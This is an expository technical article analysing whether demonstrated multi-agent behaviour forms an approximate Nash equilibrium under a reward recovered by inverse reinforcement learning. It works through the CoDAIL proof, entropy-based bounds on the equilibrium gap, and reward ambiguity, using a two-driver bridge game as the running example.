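# Demonstrated Multi-Agent Behaviour as an Approximate Nash Equilibrium Under a Recovered Reward

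## Games, equilibria and learning from demonstrations

Multi-agent imitation learning is a branch of machine learning that uses recordings of several interacting agents to learn policies (rules for choosing actions) that reproduce the interaction. The agents might be cars merging on a motorway or simulated particles chasing one another. The recordings show what these agents, called demonstrators, did but not what they were trying to achieve. Some methods therefore also infer a reward for each agent, a numerical score under which the recorded behaviour makes sense. A few come with a proof that the demonstrators were in an approximate Nash equilibrium under this recovered reward. Roughly, this means that no demonstrator could have gained much more reward by changing its own behaviour while the others kept theirs the same.

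Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known statement that demonstrated behaviour can be treated as an approximate equilibrium under some unknown reward when they introduced an algorithm called CoDAIL in *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies*. They add that the demonstrators need not be good at the task, since the method treats whatever they do this way.

Such a proof addresses only whether the demonstrators are in equilibrium under some reward. It does not establish whether the learned policies are in equilibrium under the true reward, the one the demonstrators were pursuing, which matters if those policies will meet opponents who look for weaknesses. It also does not establish whether the learned policies behave like the demonstrators. The answers to these three questions can differ, as a game with two drivers and two actions shows.

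### Markov games and best responses

The usual model of such interaction is the Markov game, which has N agents and a set of states. At each time step, every agent i simultaneously picks an action aᵢ. The current state s and the joint action a determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own reward rᵢ(s, a), which may depend on every agent's action. With a single agent, the model reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward.

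A policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s) gives the probability that agent i takes action aᵢ in state s. The joint policy π covers all the agents, π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except agent i, and π_E is the joint policy of the demonstrators. An agent's discounted return is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

Vᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps.

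Suppose now that every agent but one keeps its policy fixed. As Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, point out, the remaining agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, because the choices of the others simply become part of the randomness of its surroundings. A solution to that problem is a best response:

BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = the policies πᵢ′ that maximise Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

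An agent may have several best responses, but they all earn the same return. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies, each of which is a best response to the rest. An ε-Nash equilibrium relaxes this and allows small gains from deviating:

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ≤ ε, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, use this definition and measure returns from the starting distribution of the game. Liu and colleagues require the inequality to hold in each state, which is more demanding. (Their printed formula has the same policy on both sides, which is evidently a mistake, since their proof compares the equilibrium policy with a deviating one.) Their definition also requires only that some positive ε exist. If returns are bounded, any set of independent policies satisfies this once ε is large enough, so the definition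 is informative only when the size of ε is given.

### What ε measures

Two drivers, A and B, meet at a one-lane bridge, and each can go or wait. The game has one state and lasts one step, so an agent's return is its expected reward. In each cell of the table, A's reward comes first and B's second.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |
| A waits | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |

If A always goes and B always waits, they are in a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by changing strategy alone. A would drop from 4 to 1 by waiting, and B would drop from 3 to 0 by going.

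If B is impatient and goes one time in ten, B earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. A best response to A would earn 3, so B could gain 0.3 by deviating. A still does best by going, which earns 3.6, compared with 1.2 for waiting. The largest gain available to either driver is 0.3, so the pair of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.3 and for no smaller value.

ε is measured in units of reward, so multiplying every entry in the table by ten raises the ε of the same driving from 0.3 to 3, and dividing the original entries by a thousand lowers it to 0.0003. This matters for a recovered reward because the learning procedure sets its scale. A small ε means little until it is compared with the range of possible returns. At the bridge, no deviation can gain more than 4, so any independent driving is a 4-Nash equilibrium. In a long game with rewards between −1 and 1, Bergerault and colleagues give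 the corresponding ceiling as 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 when γ is 0.99, so an ε of 4 would be fairly tight there.

### Comparing one joint policy with another

To say how closely one joint policy resembles another, researchers commonly use the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a joint policy visits each state and joint action:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

In this form, which Liu and colleagues use, the values add up to 1/(1 − γ). Bergerault and colleagues multiply by 1 − γ so that they add up to one, which changes only the scale. The occupancy measure is useful because it is all we need to know about a policy to compute its return under a given reward. Vᵢ(π) is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) over all states and joint actions, so two joint policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same returns under any reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial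 Imitation Learning*, rely on an earlier result that occupancy measures and policies correspond one to one, since dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of a in that state. The division works only where that total is above zero, so the occupancy measure does not determine a policy's actions in states the policy never visits. This is one source of the exploitable policies that later work found.

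In a product policy the agents randomise independently in each state, so π(a | s) is the product of the individual πᵢ(aᵢ | s). In a correlated policy their choices are linked. For example, if a traffic light at the bridge lets A through half of the time and B the other half, each driver goes in half of the meetings and earns (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 on average. If the drivers toss separate coins instead, each driver's own action frequencies are the same as with the light. But both drivers are on the bridge in a quarter of the meetings and both wait in another quarter, so each earns only 2 on average.

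The traffic light also shows why the kind of equilibrium matters. Neither driver gains by disobeying it. Waiting at a green light would lower a driver's payoff from 4 to 1, and going at a red light would lower it from 3 to 0. The arrangement is therefore a correlated equilibrium, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, which also requires the agents to act independently in each state (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019, *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). CoDAIL lets an agent's action probabilities depend on the actions of the others, πᵢ(aᵢ | s, a₋ᵢ), which is somewhat at odds with a claim about Nash equilibria.

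Two numbers summarise how well the learned policies have turned out. The value gap is the largest shortfall in return that any agent suffers when the learned joint policy π replaces the demonstrators:

ValueGap(π) = maxᵢ [ Vᵢ(π_E) − Vᵢ(π) ]

The Nash gap is the most that any one agent could gain by deviating alone from π:

NashGap(π) = maxᵢ max over πᵢ′ of [ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ]

A product policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when its Nash gap is at most ε. Much of the literature, including *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), also calls the Nash gap "exploitability". For two-player zero-sum games, Freihaut and colleagues add the two players' deviation gains instead of taking the larger, so their value can be up to twice as large for the same pair of policies.

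The formula for the value gap includes the demonstrators but the formula for the Nash gap does not, so neither gap determines the other. Suppose the demonstrators obey the traffic light, and a program that copies each driver separately learns two coin-tossers. The value gap is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, but the Nash gap is zero because going and waiting both earn 2 against a coin-tosser. The learned drivers are in exact equilibrium under the true reward, yet they behave quite unlike the demonstrators. Now suppose the demonstrators are the coin-tossers and the learned drivers each go one time in three. Each learned driver still earns exactly 2, so the value gap is zero. But either could earn 8/3 by always going, so the Nash gap is 2/3.

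The right measure depends on what the agents are free to do. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) consider a navigation app that learns to recommend routes from an earlier version of itself. If every driver follows the recommendations, a value gap of zero means that all of them fare at least as well as before. If drivers can ignore the recommendations, the gains from deviating matter too. Tang and colleagues propose measuring this with the regret gap, which is the largest deviation gain under the new recommendations minus the largest under the old. When the old recommendations were an exact equilibrium, the second term is zero, so the regret gap equals the exploitability of the new ones. Viano and colleagues report that researchers in the field agree that learning an approximate equilibrium from demonstrations is significantly harder than recovering the demonstrators'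 value.

### Ways of learning from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning, the simplest approach, learns to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded state. With a small number of states, this amounts to counting. If the demonstrator waited in 45 of 50 visits to a state, the cloned policy waits there with probability 0.9. In a state that never occurs in the data, the version Freihaut and colleagues analyse picks an action uniformly at random. The well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is compounding error. A small mistake takes the learner to a state that the demonstrations barely cover, where it makes larger mistakes. Cloning each agent separately also always yields a product policy, so it loses any correlation among the demonstrators' actions that the state does not account for, as at the traffic light.

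Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which the demonstrator's return compares as favourably as possible with the return of every other policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then produce a policy from that reward. The reward may carry over to new circumstances in which the recorded actions no longer fit. Yu and colleagues also mention using it to infer what agents intend and to debug an imitation method. The approach takes a lot of computation, since each candidate reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. In addition, many different rewards can explain the same recordings.

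Most of the methods discussed here add an entropy bonus. The entropy H(π) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of −log π(a | s) along its path, and it is high when the policy acts randomly. The agent maximises its return plus λH(π), where the entropy weight λ sets the strength of the bonus. One reason for the bonus is that many policies may be optimal for the same reward (all of them are if the reward is zero everywhere). *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) uses entropy to single one out.

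The other reason is that real demonstrators make mistakes. In a one-step choice, the best policy with the bonus picks each action with probability proportional to exp(reward/λ). The impatient driver B goes one time in ten, for a reward of 0, when waiting would earn 3. With the bonus, this behaviour is optimal if λ is about 1.37. Measured by reward alone, B still falls 0.3 short of a best response, and the CoDAIL proof works by bounding shortfalls of this kind. Yu and colleagues had called Nash equilibrium incompatible with maximum-entropy methods, arguing that it assumes agents never take inferior actions. Liu and colleagues respond by relaxing the equilibrium to an approximate one.

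Adversarial imitation avoids the costly search for a reward. Ho and Ermon proved, for a single agent, that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning comes to the same thing as finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's. What counts as close depends on a penalty that the method places on candidate rewards, and with no penalty the match is exact. So one can aim at the match directly. The program runs its current policy and collects the resulting behaviour. A discriminator D, which is a classifier, learns to tell this behaviour from the demonstrations, and the policy then learns to do what the discriminator takes for the real thing. The two steps alternate. Formally, the policy minimises and the discriminator maximises

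E_{π_E}[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

Song and colleagues extended the scheme to Markov games by giving each agent its own discriminator.

The discriminator's output serves as a training reward, but calling it a recovered reward can be misleading. With unlimited data and computation, the imitation becomes perfect, the discriminator can do no better than guess, and its output settles at 0.5 everywhere. Yu and colleagues point out that no reward can then be recovered from it. Their method, MA-AIRL, structures the discriminator so that a separate reward term can be extracted. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that many later algorithms build on one of these two designs.

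### Why several agents make imitation harder

A competent demonstrator acting alone collects about as much reward as possible, but Freihaut and colleagues observe that an expert among several agents need not be maximising reward in that direct sense. Driver B, who waits and earns 3, would earn 4 if A waited instead, so B's choice makes sense only given what A does. A method that tries to infer B's reward must therefore know or assume A's policy. The difficulty returns during training, when all the agents learn at once and each one's surroundings keep changing because the others do. Liu and colleagues simplify their analysis by holding all agents but one at the demonstrators' policies, which splits the problem into N single-agent problems and lets them use Ho and Ermon's results.

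A game can also have several equilibria. The bridge game has three: A goes and B waits (returns of 4 and 3), B goes and A waits (3 and 4), or both toss coins (2 each). All three are equilibria under the same reward table, so even an observer who knew the reward perfectly could not tell which one to expect. A driver used to going first under one convention will sooner or later meet a driver used to going first under the other. *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games* (Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues) argues that predicting how people will play may be impossible even in principle when equilibria lie far apart, or when approximate equilibria lie far from any exact one.

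Some rule for choosing among equilibria is therefore necessary, and different rules can predict different behaviour. Song and colleagues define the solution of a game as the Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy. In the bridge example, this rule selects the equilibrium in which the players toss coins, and they do worse than under either convention. If the demonstrators had settled on letting A go first, a program that recovered their reward exactly and solved the game by this rule would not reproduce their behaviour.

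## The proof that demonstrators are in approximate equilibrium under a recovered reward

A method that solves a game has to choose among its equilibria. The CoDAIL theorem does not require this choice, because it starts from the recorded behaviour and concerns only whether one demonstrator could do better while the others behave as before. Liu and colleagues conclude that no demonstrator could gain more than ε under its recovered reward, where ε is the entropy weight λ times a difference in entropy. The proof is a few lines of algebra. Only the size of ε and one assumption, made in the second step, remain open to argument.

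### The argument step by step

First, pick an agent i and fix all the others at their demonstrated policies, π_E,₋ᵢ. Agent i now faces a single-agent problem. With the entropy bonus, its objective is

Jᵢ(πᵢ) = Vᵢ(πᵢ, π_E,₋ᵢ) + λH(πᵢ)

Second, apply inverse reinforcement learning to this problem, with a penalty ψ on candidate rewards. Liu and colleagues assume that it finds a reward under which the demonstrated policy π_E,i itself maximises Jᵢ. For every alternative policy πᵢ we then have

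Vᵢ(π_E) + λH(π_E,i) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π_E,₋ᵢ) + λH(πᵢ)

Third, collect the returns on one side and the entropies on the other:

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π_E,₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π_E) ≤ λ[H(π_E,i) − H(πᵢ)]

The left side is what agent i gains in plain reward by switching to πᵢ. Fourth, replace the right side by the largest value it could take in either direction:

ε = λ × max over πᵢ of |H(πᵢ) − H(π_E,i)|

Repeating these steps for each agent gives one value per agent, and ε is the largest of them. In each inequality, the other agents follow their policies in π_E, so π_E is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the game with the recovered rewards.

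Song and colleagues had earlier recovered rewards for all the agents and solved the resulting game. They had to assume that the game had only one solution, since a game's equilibria need not form a convex set. The CoDAIL proof does not need this assumption because it solves single-agent problems instead of the game. Each of these problems has one optimum, because entropy regularisation makes the optimal policy unique for a fixed reward, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

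The second step assumes that a suitable reward exists. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that one always does for a single agent with finitely many states and actions, provided its policy gives every action some positive probability. The simplest such reward is λ log π(a | s), the logarithm of the policy's own action probabilities multiplied by λ. In a Markov game we can give each demonstrator the reward λ log π_E,i(aᵢ | s). An original derivation, short enough to give in full, confirms that this works. Under this reward,

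Jᵢ(πᵢ) = −λ × E[ Σₜ γᵗ KL(πᵢ(· | sₜ) ‖ π_E,i(· | sₜ)) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. Jᵢ is therefore never above zero, and it equals zero for the demonstrated policy.

This makes the theorem very easy to satisfy. Suppose both drivers at the one-lane bridge go nine times in ten, independently, so that they meet head-on in 81% of cases. Under the true rewards, which run from 0 to 4, each driver earns 0.64 and could gain 2.16 by always waiting. Under the reward λ log π_E,i with λ = 0.1, however, a driver's best option is to go every time, which gains 0.022. The recovered rewards span only 0.22, so it is fairer to compare the gains as fractions of the reward range, which are 54% under the true rewards and 10% under the recovered ones. The drivers are in fairly close equilibrium under a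 reward that has nothing to do with getting across the bridge. Any other behaviour with some randomness in every state would also satisfy the theorem, so the existence of such a reward is not evidence that the demonstrators understood their situation.

### How large ε is

A policy that acts very randomly has high entropy, which can make the maximum in the formula for ε large. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues exclude such policies from the set of alternatives, arguing that these are rarely good solutions or plausible demonstrators. They also report using a small λ in practice.

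With discrete actions this removal is unnecessary. The reason is an original derivation, though it uses only the inequality from the third step. If πᵢ is more random than the demonstrator, the right side of that inequality is negative, so switching to πᵢ loses reward. Only less random policies can gain. And the entropy of a policy over discrete actions is never negative, since each probability is at most one and its logarithm at most zero. Dropping H(πᵢ) from the right side gives

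gain from deviating ≤ λH(π_E,i)

for every alternative policy, however random. The absolute value in the published formula hides this by treating a policy that is much more random than the demonstrator as if it were a threat. For a demonstrator who takes one of two actions 99% of the time, with λ = 0.1, the published ε is 0.064 if we keep all the alternatives, while λH(π_E,i) is 0.0056. The true largest gain under the reward λ log π_E,i is 0.0046.

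A one-state example with invented numbers illustrates the bound. A demonstrator chooses once between two actions, taking the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. With λ = 0.1, the reward λ log π_E is 0.1 × ln 0.7 = −0.036 for the first action and 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.120 for the second.

| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy bonus | Total | Gain in reward over the demonstrator |
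|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator (0.7, 0.3) | −0.061 | 0.061 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the first action | −0.036 | 0 | −0.036 | 0.025 |
| Always the second action | −0.120 | 0 | −0.120 | −0.059 |
| Each action half the time | −0.078 | 0.069 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The demonstrator has the highest total, as the second step of the proof requires. The policy with the highest reward alone always takes the first action, and it earns about 0.025 more reward than the demonstrator. The bound λH(π_E) is about 0.061, more than twice that gain. The bound is loose because it allows for a deviating policy with the same total as the demonstrator, but the policy that always takes the first action has a total 0.036 lower.

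How loose the bound is depends on the demonstrator's policy. With two actions, a demonstrator who takes each half the time has the highest possible entropy and so the largest bound, 0.069. But the reward λ log π_E is then the same for both actions, so no deviation gains anything. The bound can be fairly tight when there are many actions. If a demonstrator takes one action half the time and spreads the rest evenly over a hundred others, the best deviation gains 2.3λ against a bound of 3.0λ.

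Longer games make all these numbers grow. In any one state, the entropy of a choice among |A| actions is at most ln|A|, and the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). The worst case is therefore

ε ≤ λ ln|A| / (1 − γ)

If the choice in the example recurs forever with γ = 0.99, the best deviation gains about 2.5, λH(π_E) is about 6.1, and the worst-case bound is about 6.9. The literature on two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, contains the same expression. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) gives a slack of λ(ln|A| + ln|B|)/(1 − γ) for the two players' gains added together, where A and B are their sets of actions. That work runs the calculation in the opposite direction from CoDAIL, starting from the desired ε and asking how small λ has to be. If the players are within ε/2 of equilibrium with the entropy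 bonus, they are within ε of a Nash equilibrium without it as long as

λ ≤ (1 − γ)ε / (2(ln|A| + ln|B|))

*Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2023) relies on the same threshold. If each player has five actions, γ = 0.99 and the target is ε = 1, then λ can be at most about 0.0016.

The worst-case ε grows with the horizon, but so do the possible returns. For rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible difference in returns is 2/(1 − γ), and the worst-case ε is a fraction λ ln|A|/2 of this for any γ. With five actions, this fraction is 8% for λ = 0.1 and 80% for λ = 1. These percentages are informative in the forward setting because the rewards are fixed beforehand. In the inverse setting, λ also sets the scale of the reward λ log π_E, so a smaller λ shrinks the possible gains and the differences between rewards in the same proportion.

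### Why continuous actions break the bound

Steering angles and accelerations are continuous, so their entropy is an integral over a probability density, −∫ π(u) log π(u) du, as in *MPOGames* (2022), which models games between agents with continuous controls. A density can exceed one, so this entropy can be negative, and it falls without limit as a policy concentrates around a single action. The term −λH(πᵢ) on the right side of the third step therefore has no upper bound, and the published ε is infinite. Removing very random policies does not fix this, because the least random policies now cause the problem.

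A Gaussian policy illustrates the failure, in a calculation that is again original. In a one-step game, the demonstrator draws a steering correction from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The entropy of this policy is about −0.88. With λ = 0.1, the discrete bound λH(π_E) would be −0.088, which would mean that every deviation loses reward. But under the reward λ log π_E, always choosing a correction of exactly 0 gains λ/2 = 0.05.

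The gain here is finite and modest, even though neither formula gives it. It is finite because the Gaussian density has a maximum, so the recovered reward does too. If the demonstrator's density rose to infinity somewhere, both the reward and the gain would be unbounded. One repair is to allow only Gaussian policies with a standard deviation of at least 0.01, which rules out more precise alternatives. The inequality then limits the gain to λ ln(0.1/0.01), or about 0.23. The guarantee covers only deviations to these policies, which is reasonable if no real driver can steer more precisely.

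The other half of the proof carries over more easily. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the theory of which rewards make a policy optimal with an entropy bonus and extends it to continuous states and actions. The step from optimality with the bonus to near-optimality without it fails in the continuous case.

### The dispute over Nash equilibrium and entropy

Yu and colleagues rejected Nash equilibrium because it does not allow for inferior actions, and proposed the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE) instead. In a one-shot game, the agents start from any joint action and take turns redrawing their own actions. Each agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(reward/λ), given the current actions of the others. Over many rounds, the frequencies of the joint actions converge to the equilibrium. For longer games, Yu and colleagues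 construct the equilibrium backwards from the last time step. They assume that the demonstrators play a unique equilibrium of this kind.

Liu and colleagues reply that, once the other agents are fixed at the demonstrated policies, multi-agent maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning amounts to finding an ε-Nash equilibrium. The original objection still holds for exact equilibria, but their result shows that the inferior actions lose only a limited amount of reward, with the limit controlled by λ.

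In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, each agent maximises its reward plus an entropy bonus while the others do the same. The CoDAIL proof assumes that independent demonstrators are in such an equilibrium under the recovered rewards. In *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, Cen, Chen and Chi (2022) define one gap for quantal response equilibrium, which counts the entropy bonus, and another for Nash equilibrium, which does not. They use a small entropy weight to turn a bound on the first into a bound on the second. Their games are one-shot with payoffs between 0 and 1, so a given ε has a fixed meaning in that setting.

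With the true rewards and λ = 1, the bridge game has a quantal response equilibrium in which A goes 93% of the time and B 7%. This resembles the convention of letting A go first, with occasional lapses. Either driver could gain about 0.18 by never lapsing, which is within the bound λH of about 0.26. As λ shrinks, the lapses become rarer and the pair approaches the exact Nash equilibrium. If both drivers instead toss a coin, they are in both a Nash equilibrium and a quantal response equilibrium for every λ, because going and waiting earn the same against a coin-tosser. The two kinds of equilibrium are therefore usually, but not always, incompatible. In a one-step game, a quantal response equilibrium is also an exact Nash equilibrium only if every agent picks all its actions equally often.

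In discussing reward ambiguity, Yu and colleagues mistakenly state that no agent can raise its expected reward by departing from an LSBRE. They reason that each agent's policy is optimal with the entropy bonus, but this supports their inequality only if both sides include the bonus. Without the bonus, the one-state example above is a counterexample, because the demonstrator's policy is optimal with the bonus and the demonstrator still gains 0.025 by changing it. Their inequality omits the ε that the CoDAIL theorem includes.

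Later work has mostly followed Yu and colleagues in choosing an equilibrium concept. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021), which studies very large populations where each agent responds to the average behaviour, repeats their objection and adopts an equilibrium with an entropy bonus. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (2021) adds an argument from psychology that it may be unreasonable to assume human demonstrators have reached a Nash equilibrium, because reaching one takes perfect rationality and people often settle for choices that are satisfactory on average. Recent papers on recovering payoffs in two-player zero-sum games, such as *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026), assume a quantal response equilibrium from the outset.

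This is probably the more natural way to describe the demonstrators, since it specifies how often they make each mistake, while an ε-Nash equilibrium only limits the total reward they lose to mistakes. The theorem is still useful for translating one description into the other, but its λ need not describe the demonstrators. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers the players' degree of rationality along with their payoffs. In CoDAIL, however, the researcher chooses λ, and changing it from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the bound by ten for the same recordings.

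### When the demonstrators are not optimal under the recovered reward

That a suitable reward exists does not mean that a particular algorithm finds it. In the result by Ho and Ermon on which the CoDAIL proof relies, the learned policy minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_π_E) − λH(π)

where ψ* is a measure of mismatch that depends on the penalty ψ. If ψ is constant, any mismatch at all makes ψ* infinite, which is why the match is then exact. Ho and Ermon consider this version impractical in large environments. Most state-action pairs never occur in a finite set of recordings, and exact matching would forbid the learner from ever visiting them. It would also turn the equilibrium claim into a claim about the recorded frequencies, which only approximate π_E.

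The adversarial penalty that they use instead measures the mismatch by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero when they are equal and otherwise finite. The learner can then accept a small mismatch in exchange for more entropy, and nearly always will when λ is above zero. This is because, near a perfect match, a small change in the policy has almost no effect on the divergence but changes the entropy in direct proportion, unless the demonstrator already has maximum entropy. The optimum is then a somewhat more random policy than π_E, and the equality in the second step of the CoDAIL proof fails.

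How much this matters can be worked out for the one-state example, again as an original calculation. With λ = 0.1, the learner ends up taking the first action with probability 0.669 instead of 0.7. The recovered reward favours the first action by 0.070, and under it the demonstrator could gain 0.021 by always taking that action. A correction to the proof covers such cases. If the demonstrator's objective Jᵢ falls short of the maximum by δ, the same algebra gives

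gain from deviating ≤ λH(π_E,i) + δ

Here δ is 0.0002. Even with λ = 1, where the learner's probability drops to 0.568, δ is 0.037, compared with 0.61 for λH(π_E). So the stated assumption is false for the adversarial penalty, but in this example the conclusion still holds with a slightly larger ε.

Setting λ to zero restores the match, making the demonstrated policy the exact solution of the matching problem. Song and colleagues do this in the result that underlies their algorithm. But the discriminator can then do no better than chance, so the reward is the same for every action. Any agents, including the demonstrators, are in exact Nash equilibrium under such a reward.

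Deterministic demonstrators raise another difficulty because, as Cao and colleagues observe, the optimal policy with an entropy bonus gives every action some positive probability. Driver A, who always goes, therefore cannot be optimal under any finite reward, and the formula λ log π_E would assign waiting a reward of minus infinity. A modest reward can produce nearly the same behaviour, since a driver who waits once in a million times needs a reward difference of only about 1.4 when λ is 0.1. But we cannot tell from the recordings whether a demonstrator never takes an action or takes it once in a million times, so the size of the reward difference is arbitrary. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the underlying problem, which is that a deterministic policy shows which action is best in each state but not how much worse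 the others are.

The equilibrium claim still holds for deterministic demonstrators, by a simpler argument. Suppose each agent receives a reward of 1 for the action it was seen to take in the current state and 0 for any other action. This is one of the rewards that Cao and colleagues mention for a single agent. Each demonstrator then collects the maximum reward at every step, whatever the others do, so the group is in exact equilibrium without any entropy bonus.

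Another gap in the proof is that Liu and colleagues define an ε-Nash equilibrium by an inequality that must hold in every state, but start from returns averaged over the starting distribution. A policy that is optimal on average must be optimal in each state it reaches with positive probability, but its actions in states it never reaches don't affect the average. This is harmless if every demonstrator sometimes takes every action, because play then reaches every state that any behaviour could lead to. If the demonstrators are deterministic, there may be many states that only a mistake would lead to, and the recordings don't show what the demonstrators would do there. The gap doesn't affect an equilibrium defined by average returns from the starting distribution.

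Averaging can also hide large gains in rare states. If one game in a thousand passes through a state where an agent could gain 5, that state adds at most 0.005 to the agent's average gain. A bound that holds in every state must use the largest entropy that the demonstrator accumulates from any state onwards. The worst-case value λ ln|A|/(1 − γ) bounds the gain in every state that the proof covers.

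### Correlated demonstrators

The steps above treat the agents as independent, as the definition of a Nash equilibrium requires, but CoDAIL lets each agent's policy depend on the others' actions. The algebra still works if we fix the joint distribution of the others' actions and let agent i choose as if it could see them. H then measures only the randomness left in agent i's action once the others' actions are known, and agent i could gain at most ε, even by reacting to the others' current actions.

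If the demonstrators' choices are linked, however, π_E is not a product policy and cannot be a Nash equilibrium of any kind. The proof instead shows that it is an approximate correlated equilibrium. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, a 2019 survey, describes this as a setting where each agent receives a private signal suggesting what to do, as each driver does from a traffic light. The step from the CoDAIL inequality to this conclusion is a short original derivation. An agent that sees everyone's actions can do anything that an agent knowing only its own suggestion can do, so the same ε limits the less informed agent's gain.

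In the bridge game, Yu and colleagues' procedure, applied to the true rewards with λ = 1, settles into a noisy version of the traffic light. A goes and B waits in 47.6% of meetings, B goes and A waits in another 47.6%, and in the remaining 4.8% they both go or both wait, equally often. Each driver earns about 3.36. A driver who could see the other's move and always respond correctly would earn 3.5, a gain of 0.14, which is within the bound of 0.19. A driver who knows only its own suggestion gains nothing by disobeying it, so this is an exact correlated equilibrium. It is not even an approximate Nash equilibrium, because drivers choosing independently could not produce it.

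The example also narrows the dispute. Yu and colleagues prove that in an LSBRE, each agent's policy, given the others' actions, maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus when the others' behaviour is held fixed. The second step of the CoDAIL proof uses almost the same condition if its policies may depend on the others' actions. For linked demonstrators, the two papers therefore make nearly the same assumption, which should not be called "Nash".

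The name "Nash equilibrium" may still fit the demonstrators in Liu and colleagues' simulations, which learned with the help of models that predict the other agents' actions. If each agent draws its predictions privately and acts on them, the agents' actions are independent given the state, even though each policy formally depends on the others' actions. We can't assume the same of people in recordings. Whether real drivers at the bridge count as independent depends partly on what the recording includes. If the state includes the colour of the traffic light, two drivers who obey it act independently in each state and can be in a Nash equilibrium. But if the camera missed the light, the same driving looks correlated, and the theorem supports only the weaker claim.

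## Theory on how many rewards fit the same behaviour

Any independent behaviour is an equilibrium under some reward, and usually under infinitely many. The CoDAIL theorem's claim that the demonstrated behaviour is an approximate equilibrium under a recovered reward is therefore informative about the demonstrators only if we restrict which rewards we allow.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour by independently acting demonstrators an exact Nash equilibrium. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about one-step games.

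An entropy bonus rules out the zero reward in most cases, because an agent with nothing to gain except the bonus would act uniformly at random. The reward λ log π_E,i is harder to exclude. The KL divergence has already shown that it makes any fully random policy optimal with the bonus. A second derivation shows why this holds whatever the dynamics of the game. If the other agents keep their policies fixed, the most that agent i can earn from state s onwards, bonus included, satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

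V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp( [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)] / λ )

Here a is agent i's own action, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the next state and the actions of the others. The optimal policy is

π(a | s) = exp( [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) − V(s)] / λ )

If r = λ log π_E,i and V = 0 in every state, the term inside the exponential becomes log π_E,i(a | s), so the sum is the total probability of all the actions, which is one, and its logarithm is zero. V = 0 therefore solves the equation, and it is the only solution because γ is below one. The second formula then gives back π_E,i. The transition probabilities enter only through E V(s′), which is zero, so they have no effect, and the same reward would fit the same driving whether the bridge is dry, is icy or collapses under two cars.

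Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives all the rewards that fit:

r(s, a) = λ log π_E,i(a | s) + V(s) − γ E V(s′)

V can be any function of the state, and Cao and colleagues proved for a single agent that each choice of V gives exactly one reward. The terms in V are an example of reward shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the best policies unchanged. Along any path, the discounted sum of V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁) equals V(s₀) because the later terms cancel. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect the gains from deviating. In a game, even more rewards fit the same behaviour, because agent i's reward can also depend on the other agents' actions, and the formula fixes only its average over those actions.

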